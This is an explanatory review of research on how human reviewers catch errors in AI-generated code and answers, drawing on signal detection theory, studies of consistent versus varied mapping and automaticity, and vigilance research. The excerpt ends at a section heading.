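# How well people catch errors in AI-generated code and answers: the effects of familiarity and workload

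## What does it mean to miss an error in AI output?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write code and answer questions, and some of their output is wrong. The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output before anyone relies on it. Chatbot companies ask users to double-check answers, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Coding agents stop to ask a programmer for approval, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems. These safeguards do little good if the person misses the error. Psychologists studied such failures in radiologists and factory inspectors long before chatbots existed, and their terms also apply to the review of AI output, with a few adjustments.

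### The reviewer's task

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a short function that ChatGPT wrote for HumanEval, a collection of programming problems that researchers use to score language models. The task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The function finds the common elements and sorts them, but its last line turns the sorted list into a set, a data structure that does not preserve order. The numbers happened to come out in the right order on HumanEval's own test inputs, so the function passed. Liu and colleagues exposed the fault with one more input, in which both lists were 6, 8, 1.

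A reviewer of this function has to read it, work out what it should return (1, 6, 8), compare that with what the code will do, and decide whether to flag it. A reviewer can fail at any of these steps. Someone who stops reading at the sorting step never reaches the bad line, and someone who reaches it without knowing how sets behave can't work out what the code will return. Another reviewer might notice the set and have a slight doubt about it, but remember that the tests passed and approve the code anyway.

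The hard part of checking a factual answer is usually working out what the correct answer would be. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and a different year (2002, 2005 and 2007), and all the titles and years were wrong. Anyone who sees the three answers together can tell that at least two are false, but a normal user sees only one, and it reads like a plausible dissertation title. A careful programmer can find the fault in the sorting function from the code and the task description alone, but a reviewer checking a dissertation title must already know it or look it up.

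Both examples have a definite right answer, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and programs often have no single correct version to check against. Someone therefore has to decide which outputs are wrong, and by what standard, before anyone can count the misses.

### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to flag

A reviewer who flags a wrong output scores a *hit*, and one who accepts it commits a *miss*. Flagging a correct output is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they flag.

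These terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, such as listening for a tone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for people who check AI systems. The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some arouse less than correct outputs that look odd. The reviewer flags any output that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones, regardless of the criterion.

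Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the formulas. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong outputs arouse and the average that correct ones arouse. When d' is zero, the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, c, is how far the reviewer's threshold for flagging an output lies above or below the neutral point, where the suspicion curves for wrong and correct outputs cross. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting outputs.

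Take 2,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and four imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs flagged (of 200) | Correct outputs flagged (of 1,800) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 90 | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 80 | 27 | 40% | 1.5% | 1.92 | 1.21 |
| C | 80 | 270 | 40% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 30% | 2.5% | 1.44 | 1.24 |

The result is 0.253 − (−1.645), or about 1.90, for A and −0.253 − (−2.170), or about 1.92, for B, so they distinguish errors from correct output about equally well. B misses 120 errors while A misses 80 because B requires more evidence before flagging. If B flagged as readily as A, B would also catch about 60% of the errors.

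B and C both missed 60% of errors, but C raised ten times as many false alarms and is far worse at telling good output from bad. A manager who knew only that each had missed 120 errors might send both on a training course, when B may only need to be told to speak up sooner. The same problem arises in factory inspection. Inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a change in criterion. Remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity.

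Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well someone catches errors. A catches 50% more errors than B but judges only 91.5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 92.7% for B. Someone who approved every output without reading it would score 90%.

Whether B's reluctance to flag errors is a fault depends partly on how serious the errors are. Moving from B's criterion to A's catches 40 more errors but raises 63 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if the errors are security holes but not if they are misplaced commas. The answer also depends on whether the person or the AI system is the better judge. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a bias towards accepting the AI system's proposals helps when the system is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

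Reviewer D shows a limit of the method. D has the same skill and criterion as A but reads only half of the outputs and approves the rest unread. D therefore has half as many hits and false alarms as A, which gives D a lower d' and a higher c. So a drop in measured sensitivity may mean that the reviewer missed errors while reading or skipped some of the outputs. Distinguishing these requires other evidence, such as reading times.

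The d' formula also has technical limits. It separates sensitivity from criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide, which researchers cannot test from yes-or-no decisions alone. Some use A' instead, which does not assume normal curves and typically runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). A and B have equal d', but their A' scores are 0.87 and 0.84, so whether they count as equal depends slightly on the measure. If a reviewer never raises a false alarm, as can easily happen in a study with few items, z(F) is infinite and the analyst has to adjust the false-alarm rate to calculate d'. A study that plants errors in a document and counts only how many people find measures the hit rate but not false alarms.

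Working with AI can shift people's criterion without reliably changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. Compared with people who worked alone, they needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there. Their c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on how the system presented its advice, but neither accuracy nor d' differed reliably between the groups. The "signal" here was the theme, so the study measured how advice affects a person's own judgement, and only indirectly how people catch bad advice. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no different criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift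 as novices, which is a stronger claim than an experiment on lay participants can support.

### Familiarity, workload and variability

The idea that people catch familiar errors more easily is ambiguous, because a reviewer can be familiar with three things: the subject, such as how lenders calculate interest; the particular text or code, which the reviewer may have written or read many times; and the type of error, such as a loop that stops one step early. A programmer can know that type of error well without knowing anything about interest.

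An experiment on AI reviewers shows that familiarity with a subject can differ greatly from familiarity with a type of error, though people may behave differently. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested the language model Claude on sets of five Python functions, with one bug planted in each function. When the bugs were textbook cases, such as an off-by-one error or a mishandled leap year, Claude found all five in every run. When recognising the bug required domain knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. For one function that interpolated rates, Claude raised a concern about sorting in all five runs, but missed the wrong interpolation method and declared the code correct.

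*Workload* also covers different demands: how much the reviewer must hold in memory, how many tasks run at once, how little time there is, and how much material is waiting. *Cognitive load* refers only to the memory demand. People who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can face all of these demands together. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who grant permissions while pursuing their own goal, keep track of a plan with many steps, and receive dense output faster than they can review it. An experiment in which people memorise digits while searching a display is relevant to memory demand, but it doesn't directly apply to a programmer who has forty changes to approve by evening and nothing else to remember.

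The word "variable" is especially confusing because the literature applies it to signs, errors and machines, and evidence about one kind of variability does not settle anything about the others. A sign is variable if its meaning changes. For example, converting a list to a set is a bug when order matters but good practice when it does not, so a reviewer cannot learn to flag every conversion on sight. Psychologists call this *varied mapping*. In *consistent mapping*, a sign always calls for the same response. Errors are variable when they come in many types, though each type might still have its own dependable sign, as a spelling mistake does. A machine is variable when its reliability changes, for instance when a coding assistant does well for a week and badly on the next project.

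### Four accounts of why reviewers miss errors

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe error detection as depending on how detectable the errors are and what the overseer is able to do. The conditions they list include knowledge, motivation and available time. Each of the main explanations for missed errors emphasizes a different condition.

The attention account draws on laboratory findings that people detect targets quickly and almost effortlessly only after long practice with consistent mapping, where a given sign always means the same thing. Checking varied material stays slow and uses limited attention. If this explains misses in review, reviewers should miss more errors as their workload rises, mostly unfamiliar errors or errors whose signs change meaning. They should still catch errors that they have had long practice spotting and whose signs stay constant.

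Perhaps reviewers trust AI too much. They may check its output less than they should because it is usually right (*automation complacency*), or follow it when it is wrong. If so, we would expect them to miss errors more often when the AI has been more reliable, and to miss easy errors that they would catch in a colleague's work.

Reviewers may also miss an error because they know too little to judge the output. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that a programmer can approve an AI system's change while wrongly believing they understand it, whereas writing the change unaided would have required them to understand the code. If so, reviewers should miss more errors in subjects they don't know well, and extra time or a lighter workload should help little unless they can use it to learn or look things up.

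The remaining account attributes missed errors to the output itself, which looks right whether or not it is. Kalai and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods, and Spinellis makes the same complaint about generated code. If polished output is no more likely to be correct, even rested, sceptical and knowledgeable reviewers should miss errors when they judge by reading, and running the code or consulting a source should help far more than rereading.

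These causes can act together. The programmer who approves the sorting function may be unsure how sets work, reassured by the passing tests, misled by the tidy code, and reviewing the thirtieth change of the afternoon. One cause can also strengthen another, since a busy reviewer has more reason to rely on the machine. So a finding that misses rise with workload is not by itself evidence for the attention account. The experiment must also compare familiar with unfamiliar errors, and constant with changing signs, under the same workload and with the machine's reliability held steady.

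## What kind of practice makes detection easy under load?

The attention account comes from laboratory experiments of the 1970s and early 1980s in which people searched for letters and digits on a screen. The participants did not review anything like a program or a factual answer. But the experimenters varied the workload separately from whether the signs people looked for stayed the same, and they followed the same people through thousands of trials, so they could see what practice changed. Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published the central experiments in a pair of articles in 1977. The second article, *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977), describes the task from the first and uses it to trace how people learn.

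### Searching for letters and digits

Each trial begins with the *memory set*, one to four characters for the participant to remember. A dot then appears for half a second, and 20 *frames* follow one another at a fixed pace. Each frame has four positions arranged in a square. One to four of them hold characters, and any others hold meaningless patterns of dots. On half of the trials, one of the frames contains a memorised character, the *target*. All other characters in the frames are *distractors*. The participant responds on seeing a target, or reports at the end that there was none.

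In these experiments, load is the number of memorised characters multiplied by the number in each frame. With four characters in memory and two in the frame, participants have eight pairs to compare before the next frame appears.

Shiffrin and Schneider give these examples of successive trials under the two mappings:

| Trial | Consistent: memory set | Distractors | Target | Varied: memory set | Distractors | Target |
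|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 4 8 1 | K G J C M | 4 | M J D G | C F H K L | D |
| 2 | 2 5 8 3 | C H F L D | none | C J K H | L G D F M | none |
| 3 | 1 7 3 9 | K G F D M | 7 | G M C H | D L F K J | none |
| 4 | 6 5 8 2 | C M J K D | 8 | J L K F | C D G H M | L |

In the varied trials, the letter D is the target in trial 1 but a distractor that the participant must ignore in the other three, so practice cannot make reacting to D a good habit. In the consistent trials, any digit that appears in a frame is the target, so reacting to digits is always correct.

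People missed many more targets as the load rose under varied mapping, but load made almost no difference under consistent mapping. Even the hardest consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one. With consistent mapping, people could manage with frames that lasted about 100 milliseconds or less, while the experimenters used frames of up to 800 milliseconds for varied mapping.

A companion experiment showed a single frame per trial and timed the responses. Schneider and Fisk (1982), in *Degree of consistent training*, report that on trials with a target and four characters in memory, each extra character on the screen added about 3 milliseconds to the response time under consistent mapping and about 75 under varied mapping. Going from one displayed character to four therefore added about 9 milliseconds under consistent mapping and 225 under varied mapping.

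These figures are the slopes of a line plotting response time against the number of characters on the screen. Schneider and Shiffrin explained the steep line with a model in which people make one comparison at a time. They check one memorised character against everything in the frame, then move to the next, and stop when they find a match. On average, they stop about halfway through when the target is present, but they must make every comparison when it is absent. Each extra character should therefore add about twice as much time when there is no target, and under varied mapping it did.

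A flat slope means that checking four characters takes barely longer than checking one, though the check still takes time and the person may still make mistakes. Schneider and Shiffrin took the flat slope as a sign of *automatic processing*, in which people compare all the characters at once and the target draws their attention without a deliberate search. They attributed the steep slope to *controlled processing*, which is slow, takes effort and depends on working memory. Response times don't directly show which kind of processing people use, and most of the later dispute is about that inference.

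### What thousands of trials change

The participants in the first article already knew the difference between digits and letters. To watch the skill develop from the beginning, Shiffrin and Schneider ran a consistent task with only letters. Four new participants searched for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. They held four letters in memory, and each 200-millisecond frame showed two letters.

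In the first 60 trials, the participants had a hit rate of 56% and a false-alarm rate of 13%, about what other people had achieved under varied mapping. After 1,500 trials, the rates were about 90% and 3%. By the formulas in the previous section, d' rose from about 1.3 to about 3.2, while c fell only from about 0.5 to 0.3. So practice mainly raised their sensitivity. They said that for about the first 600 trials they kept repeating the memory set in their heads, and after that they gradually stopped and only glanced at it.

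After 600 more trials with shorter frames, Shiffrin and Schneider restored the original pace and swapped the two halves of the alphabet, so the old targets became distractors. Although they told the participants about the swap, the hit rate dropped well below where it had been on the first day, before any practice. People needed about 2,100 trials after the swap to return to the 90% that they had first reached after about 900. After 2,400, they were roughly where they had been after 1,500 original trials. *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention* (Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, 1982) later mixed these two comparisons by equating 2,400 reversed trials with 900 original ones.

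Longer practice made the damage worse. In another experiment, participants had already done about 20,000 trials, some searching for letters among digits and the others for digits among letters. When Shiffrin and Schneider reversed the roles, the share of two-target trials on which people found both targets fell from about 80% to about 20%. It hardly recovered over 12 blocks of 132 trials, and after another 18 blocks at a slower pace there was still no sign of automatic detection. Every participant had predicted that the swap would make no difference. It made almost no difference to their varied searches, where they had no habit to unlearn.

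This second reversal also shows that knowing digits from letters cannot by itself explain the original results. Digits and letters were just as distinct after the swap, so if that knowledge alone had made targets easy to find, people should have kept finding them easily.

The habit can also get in the way of other searches. In a further experiment, people had to look for targets along one diagonal of the square and ignore the other. Under varied mapping, ordinary letters on the irrelevant diagonal did not lower detection. But when Shiffrin and Schneider put a character there that participants had long practised as a target, it drew their attention even though they knew it was irrelevant. Participants found only 62% of the real targets that appeared at the same moment as the old target, and 77% when the old target came 200 milliseconds later. An editor who reacts to every misplaced comma might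 have the same trouble when asked to read only for the argument.

### When a sign is only partly dependable

In the 1977 experiments, a character either always required a response or required one on some trials and not on others. Most signs of an error in real material probably fall between these extremes. Schneider and Fisk therefore asked how much inconsistency it takes to disrupt learning.

The nine participants memorised one letter at the start of each trial and watched 12 frames of four letters, each frame lasting 110 milliseconds including a mask. The memorised letter always appeared once, and participants pressed one of four buttons to show where. Letters differed in how often they appeared as distractors on other trials. In each block of 85 practice trials, one letter was the target ten times and never a distractor (10:0). Three others were also targets ten times, but were distractors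 on 5, 10 or 20 trials (10:5, 10:10 and 10:20). The remaining five letters had a ratio of 9:61 and served as the varied condition. The experimenters rotated the letters between conditions from one participant to the next, so that no letter shape was tied to one ratio.

Each person completed 6,720 trials over ten sessions, including six test blocks in which the letters with the first four ratios appeared only as targets. Detection improved most for the 10:0 letter and was still improving at the end, after 840 trials with it as a target. Detection of the 9:61 letters levelled off at about 52% after some 167 target trials each. Detection of the 10:20 letter levelled off at about 57%, which was not reliably better. The 10:10 letter ended about halfway between the best and worst conditions. Clear differences between the ratios appeared only from the fourth test on.

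Practice at finding a letter did not explain these results, since people had searched for the 10:20 letter exactly as often as for the 10:0 letter and had found it about 82% as often. They did not get better at finding the 10:20 letter despite thousands of trials, a tone after every error and a running score. This is a reason to doubt that reviewers will improve simply by reviewing a lot. The differences between neighbouring ratios are less certain than the overall trend. Neither the difference between 10:0 and 10:5 nor the one between 10:5 and 10:10 was statistically reliable, but with nine people and one letter per ratio, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

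In the second part of the experiment, the same people had to find these letters while also looking for one of the 9:61 letters. That was their main task, and the experimenters scored only that, but participants were also to report any of the four other letters that appeared instead. All four now had perfectly consistent roles, but in the first five blocks people detected the former 10:10 letter only 12% of the time and the former 10:20 letter 5% of the time, after a correction for guessing. Both figures are close to chance. People had detected the same letters more than half the time when they had nothing else to look for.

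Over 40 blocks, detection of the four letters rose by an average of 39 percentage points, but the 10:0 letter kept an advantage of about 30 points over the 10:20 letter. Performance on the main task fell by only 5 points, and this drop was not reliable. When participants had to search for two varied letters instead of one, accuracy fell by 25 points, so the main task left little spare attention. People seem to have detected the dependable letters with very little attention. Schneider and Fisk mention two possible causes of the improvement with practice. People may have been learning to combine the two tasks, and the former 10:20 letter was getting consistent practice for the first time.

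Schneider and Fisk's experiment shows that learning gets worse as a sign becomes less dependable, but it gives no cut-off that would apply to anything else. They warn against concluding that a sign becomes useless once it is a false lead twice as often as a true one. A target letter appeared in one frame of its trial, but a distractor appeared in 11.75 frames on average. Counted by frames, 10:20 becomes 10:235, and 10:5, a ratio at which people did well, becomes about 10:59. Schneider and Fisk suggest that what matters is how often a person actively looks at the sign and discards it, which will depend on the task and the display.

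### Searching for meanings while remembering digits

Single letters are simple targets. Fisk and Schneider then tested whether people could learn to detect a meaning in the same way. They gave participants the names of one to four categories, then showed them two words and asked whether either belonged to one of the categories.

*Generalization of Memory Scanning and Visual Search Principles* (Fisk, 1982) reports that each extra category in memory added 92 milliseconds to response time under varied mapping, but only 2 milliseconds under consistent mapping. When people searched for particular words instead of categories, the added time per word fell only from 48 to 18 milliseconds. This smaller gain is odd if consistent practice simply switches people from one mode to another, since the words were mapped as consistently as the categories.

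In the more demanding test, participants held a string of digits in memory and repeated it in order while also judging whether each of 16 words was a four-footed animal, a part of the human body, a fruit or a piece of furniture. Schneider and colleagues report that people at first thought this was impossible, but after training they did both tasks with a loss of under 2% on either. When the target categories varied, doing both tasks together caused a substantial loss. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the memory load a reviewer might experience, because participants had to keep something unrelated in mind while processing what the words meant.

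In one experiment, participants searched two diagonals on the screen at once. They looked for letters along one (consistent search) and for a particular digit among digits along the other (varied search), and did both about as well as either alone. When both diagonals required varied search, sensitivity, measured by A', fell by 10 to 15% on each, and long training did not remove the loss.

But most of these experiments never presented the two targets at the same time, which limits the claim that consistent search doesn't impair a second task. When Schneider and Fisk tested two trained participants with a target word and a target digit together, detection was 46% worse for words and 34% worse for digits than when the targets came at least four seconds apart. Another 1,000 trials, most with targets close together, reduced the loss to under 20%. So watching for a familiar target may take almost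 no attention, but noticing one still interrupts whatever else the person is doing. A reviewer who spots an error has to think about it and may miss the next one.

Alcohol and long watches also reduce a person's capacity, and both harm varied search more than consistent search. Fisk and Schneider found that at a blood alcohol level of 0.1%, detection fell by 2.2% in consistent search and 9.6% in varied search. It fell by 28.3% when participants had a second inconsistent mapping to deal with. These results agree with those of the digit-memory experiment, although being drunk or tired is different from having too many things to remember.

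Other psychologists doubted that consistency was necessary for combining tasks. In *Dividing Attention Without Alternation or Automaticity*, Hirst, Spelke and colleagues (1980) trained people to read one passage while writing down another from dictation. They argued that dividing attention is a skill with no fixed ceiling, like running, where performance depends on how hard people are willing to train. Schneider and colleagues replied that two varied searches keep interfering with each other even when people practise them together, so practice at combining tasks cannot be enough. That is a good answer for search, but for reading and dictation they could only suppose that at least one of the tasks had become largely automatic. Readers meet new sentences all the time, and nobody had shown which parts of the tasks were consistent enough to become automatic.

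### Shape, strategy or automatic attention?

If automatic detection takes thousands of consistent trials, people without that practice should show a steep slope under either mapping. Chow (1986) tested this in *Automatic detection, consistent mapping, and training* with two groups of 12 students. The students saw a target character, then a display of one, two or four characters for 20 milliseconds, and had to decide whether the target was there. Targets and distractors kept the same roles within a session of 300 trials but could change roles in the next, so nobody had long consistent practice.

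In the first experiment, which used digits and angular letters, each added character lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point under consistent mapping and 4.7 points under varied mapping. In the second, which used round and angular letters, the drops were 1.6 and 4.5 points. Neither drop under consistent mapping was reliably different from zero. Chow concluded that the students were probably selecting targets by their physical features, such as curves and straight lines. A round letter among angular ones stands out at once without practice.

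Chow's results show that a flat slope does not prove a long-practised habit, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that consistent practice matters. Each slope is based on only three display sizes, and participants had just one character to remember and no second task. Letter shape also cannot explain why detection collapsed when Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the two halves of the alphabet, because the letters looked the same before and after. It cannot explain the effect of the ratios either, because Schneider and Fisk rotated which letters they used in each condition.

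Chow's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Schneider and Shiffrin never stated how much training automatic processing requires. They can explain a flat slope by saying that the practice was sufficient, and any other slope by saying that it was too short. Fisk and Schneider even called whatever people do under consistent mapping "automatic", which turns the theory's main claim into a definition.

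In *Restructuring versus Automaticity*, Cheng (1985) instead attributed the improvement to people reorganising the task with practice so that it takes fewer steps. Someone who has to remember 2, 5, 8 and 3 can forget the individual digits and look for any digit, which replaces four comparisons per character with one. That comparison still requires attention, but adding digits to the memory set adds no work.

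In one of Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments, memory load stopped mattering after practice even though no letter consistently meant "target". They divided eight consonants into two fixed groups, such as G, M, F, P and C, N, H, D. On each trial, one group, chosen at random, supplied the targets and the other supplied the distractors, so every letter kept changing roles. At first people did worse with four letters in memory than with two, but after 24 sessions the difference had disappeared. It remained with eight other consonants that never formed fixed groups. So people had learned the groups and searched for a whole group at a time.

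Schneider and Shiffrin replied to Cheng in 1985 that learning categories is different from developing automatic processing. According to Chow, they noted that participants in this experiment did about equally well with either memory load after switching to consistent mapping. Chow objected that equal performance need not indicate automatic processing. This objection is strong because, in the grouped condition, the difference between memory loads had already disappeared under varied mapping.

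The reversal of digits and letters supports their reply better. People could still use the difference between the two kinds of character after the reversal, and it seems they did, because they found more targets with 120-millisecond frames than they had in varied search with 200-millisecond frames. But they did far worse than before the reversal. Restructuring accounts for part of the skill in these experiments. The part that stopped helping after the reversal, and then interfered with the new task, looks more like a habit of attending to particular characters.

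### Remembering the answer

Schneider and Shiffrin thought practice frees people from a limit on attention. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, instead explained the effect of practice by the knowledge people gain. Beginners work out each answer by a general method. Each time they attend to an item, they store a separate memory of that encounter, and attending to the same item again retrieves those memories. They can then respond with the remembered solution or the worked-out one, whichever comes first. Their performance is automatic once they answer from memory every time.

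Logan's example is a child learning to add. At first the child counts up to find that 4 and 3 make 7. After enough repetitions, the child remembers the answer. The child can still count, but counting is now too slow to be useful.

The theory also explains why practice brings large gains early and small ones later. Response times on most tasks follow a curve of the form

RT = a + bN^(−c)

where N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest time that the person can reach, b is the amount by which practice can shorten the response, and c is the rate of learning. Suppose that a is 500 milliseconds, b is 1,000 and c is 0.5. The first response takes 1,500 milliseconds, the hundredth takes 600 and the ten-thousandth takes 510. As more encounters accumulate, there is a better chance that one of them comes to mind quickly, but each new one makes less difference. Logan's theory requires the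 variability of the responses to shrink at the same rate c, which is a more specific prediction than most theories of skill had offered.

Consistency matters because inconsistent practice leaves conflicting memories. Someone who has seen the letter D fifty times as a target and fifty times as a distractor has a hundred memories of it, half linked to one response and half to the opposite one. Load matters less after practice because most of the difficulty was in working out the answer, which a person who remembers it no longer has to do. They still have to attend to an item to store or retrieve anything about it, so they can't remember the answer to something they skipped.

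Logan's account also blurs the distinction between two explanations of missed errors, shortage of attention and lack of knowledge. If Logan is right, unpractised reviewers struggle under load because they have nothing to retrieve from memory and must work everything out. The knowledge that would help them is very specific, since people learn particular responses to particular items, so it should transfer poorly to new ones.

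Later work supports the idea that the benefits of practice are tied to specific things, but doesn't settle how specific. *What is automatized during perceptual categorization?* had 27 people each sort images into categories over 12,300 trials, with the correct response to half of the images reversed every third session. It concluded that people had automatised the rule when the categories followed a simple one, and otherwise had automatised links between images and responses. Kovacs and Ashby (2022), in *On what it means to automatize a rule*, examined rules more closely in two experiments with about 633,000 trials in total. They found that practice had automatised responses to a set of images with similar values on one visual dimension, but not the rule as a person might put it into words. This gives some reason to doubt that repeating a checklist item such as "check the boundary cases"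 will teach a reviewer to spot a bad boundary at a glance.

Practice may not make detection easy for everyone. Speelman and Muller Townsend (2015), in *Attaining Automaticity in the Visual Numerosity Task is Not Automatic*, repeated an experiment in which people practised counting the items in a display until they appeared to rely on memory instead. The group's average results showed the same shift as before, but the researchers also examined individuals because an average can change smoothly even when some people change a great deal and others hardly at all. The attention experiments often trained four to nine people, too few to show how many programmers or editors would develop the skill.

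### What remains without two separate modes

Some evidence suggests that people use only one kind of search, with varying efficiency. *Visual-memory search* (Cousineau and Larochelle, 2004) compared consistent and varied mapping with an arrangement in which whole sets of characters changed roles from trial to trial. A clear difference in kind between targets and distractors, such as digits against letters, improved search efficiency more than anything else. A single model with no switch from controlled to automatic processing also reproduced the response times in nearly all conditions. In this model, people compare features of the characters and learn with practice to compare fewer of them.

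In Cousineau and Larochelle's experiment, consistent mapping still helped when all the characters were of the same kind. Combining memory load with display load hurt people less under consistent mapping than when the sets switched between being targets and distractors, even after the researchers allowed for the different amounts of practice per target. So consistency still had an effect in their results, but a smaller one than had been thought.

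The founders of the two-mode theory had already moved partway towards this position. In 1982, Schneider and Fisk described automatic processing as graded, because detection improved gradually as the letters became more dependable. That same year, Schneider and colleagues adopted the working assumption that people use a mixture of both processes for practically every task. They also reported that 30 days of consistent training reduced a memory-search slope only from 28 to 19 milliseconds per item. It is more natural to say that these people had become somewhat faster at a task that still took attention than to say that they had failed to become automatic because the slope was not flat.

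If automaticity is a matter of degree, a practised check may still take some attention, and a person under load may miss some familiar errors and catch some unfamiliar ones. The theory still predicts that load hurts detection less when people look for signs that they have practised finding and whose meaning hasn't changed. This is compatible with both Logan's and Cheng's accounts, and the digit-memory and ratio experiments support it directly, whatever the mechanism turns out to be.

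Which mechanism is right matters more for deciding how to help reviewers. If overloaded reviewers lack attention, the obvious remedy is to take other work away. Logan's theory suggests showing them many examples of the error, and Cheng's suggests teaching them a shorter way to do the check. A lighter load would probably help under all three theories, so its success would not show which is right. A better test would be to give reviewers new examples of a type of error they have practised, because Logan's theory predicts that the practice will carry over poorly. Fisk's participants did carry their practice over to unpractised words from the same category, so a strict version of Logan's theory is probably too narrow.

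## What happens when review is long and errors are rare?

The search experiments of the 1970s used short trials, half of which contained a target. A reviewer may read for an hour and come across one error, or none. Psychologists have mostly studied long tasks and rare targets separately. People detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch (the *vigilance decrement*), and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the *low-prevalence effect*). *Prevalence* is the share of items that contain a target or, for a reviewer, an error.

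### The decline during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They had extensive training and every reason to do well, but the longer they watched, the more often they missed blips on their screens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the alertness of tank crews, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Mackworth had people watch a clock-like hand move in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

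A telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15 minutes.

More complicated work does not always produce a steeper decline. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their detection rate began to fall from the first signal. Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed signals throughout. So if reviewers do as well in the third hour as in the first, that doesn't show they are catching most of the errors.

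### Does practice protect a long search?

If detection declines because people cannot sustain the effort of controlled search, it should decline less when the search takes little effort. Fisk and Schneider tested this in *Control and Automatic Processing During Tasks Requiring Sustained Attention* (1981), in which people searched a continuous stream of frames for 50 minutes. Schneider and colleagues report that sensitivity (A') fell from 0.91 to 0.81 under varied mapping, where the same item is sometimes a target and sometimes a distractor. Under consistent mapping, after several hundred training trials, the drop was small and not statistically reliable.

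Consistent practice reduced the decline in hit rate over a long session but did not prevent it. Schneider (1982) reports in *Automatic/Control Processing Concepts and Their Implications for the Training of Skill* that the hit rate fell by about 15% under consistent mapping and about 35% under varied mapping. If sensitivity held steady while hits fell, people had probably become less willing to respond.

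The fall in sensitivity under varied mapping may also be smaller than it looks. McCarley and colleagues showed in simulations that A' drops whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stays the same. For example, a person with a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion catches 84% of targets and has an A' of 0.91. If that person keeps the same d' but becomes so strict that they catch only 50%, their A' falls to 0.86. A criterion shift of that size would account for about half of the decline that Fisk and Schneider measured. The two kinds of search would still differ in hit rate, but less of that difference would come from a loss of sensitivity.

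### Comparing with something held in memory

Fisk and Schneider found the largest declines when people had to direct controlled processing at the task repeatedly. An experiment Raja Parasuraman published in 1979 suggests that holding a standard in memory is one such demand. People listened to sounds for 45 minutes, at a rate of 15 or 30 a minute. Some heard bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone, so each burst held all the information they needed. Others heard tones and had to report any that were slightly louder, which meant comparing each tone with their memory of the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, but d' fell only when people had to remember the standard and the sounds came 30 times a minute.

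A listener who has to compare each item with a remembered standard does extra work every time, because they must keep the standard in mind even when nothing is wrong. When items come quickly, the listener has little time to recover between comparisons. Similarly, a reviewer may have to check a function against a requirement they read ten minutes earlier. They have less to remember if both are on the screen.

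But memory may not fully explain Parasuraman's result. *The vigilance decrement* raises an alternative explanation: people respond less to an event that keeps repeating, and a slightly louder tone is more like the ordinary tones than a tone in noise is like plain noise. Fisk and Schneider thought their own experiments ruled this out.

The rule about memory and pace does not clearly extend to symbols, the kind of material reviewers read. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in most. With sounds and lights, a faster pace made the loss much worse when people had to remember a standard. With letters, digits and other symbols, a faster pace made the loss slightly smaller when people had to remember a standard and worse when they did not.

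The type of check also mattered in a more realistic task, a simulated air-traffic study listed in the US Federal Aviation Administration's research index, *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*. People got worse during each session at deciding whether aircraft were in conflict, but they identified altitude malfunctions about as well at the end as at the beginning.

### Worse judgement, more caution or not looking

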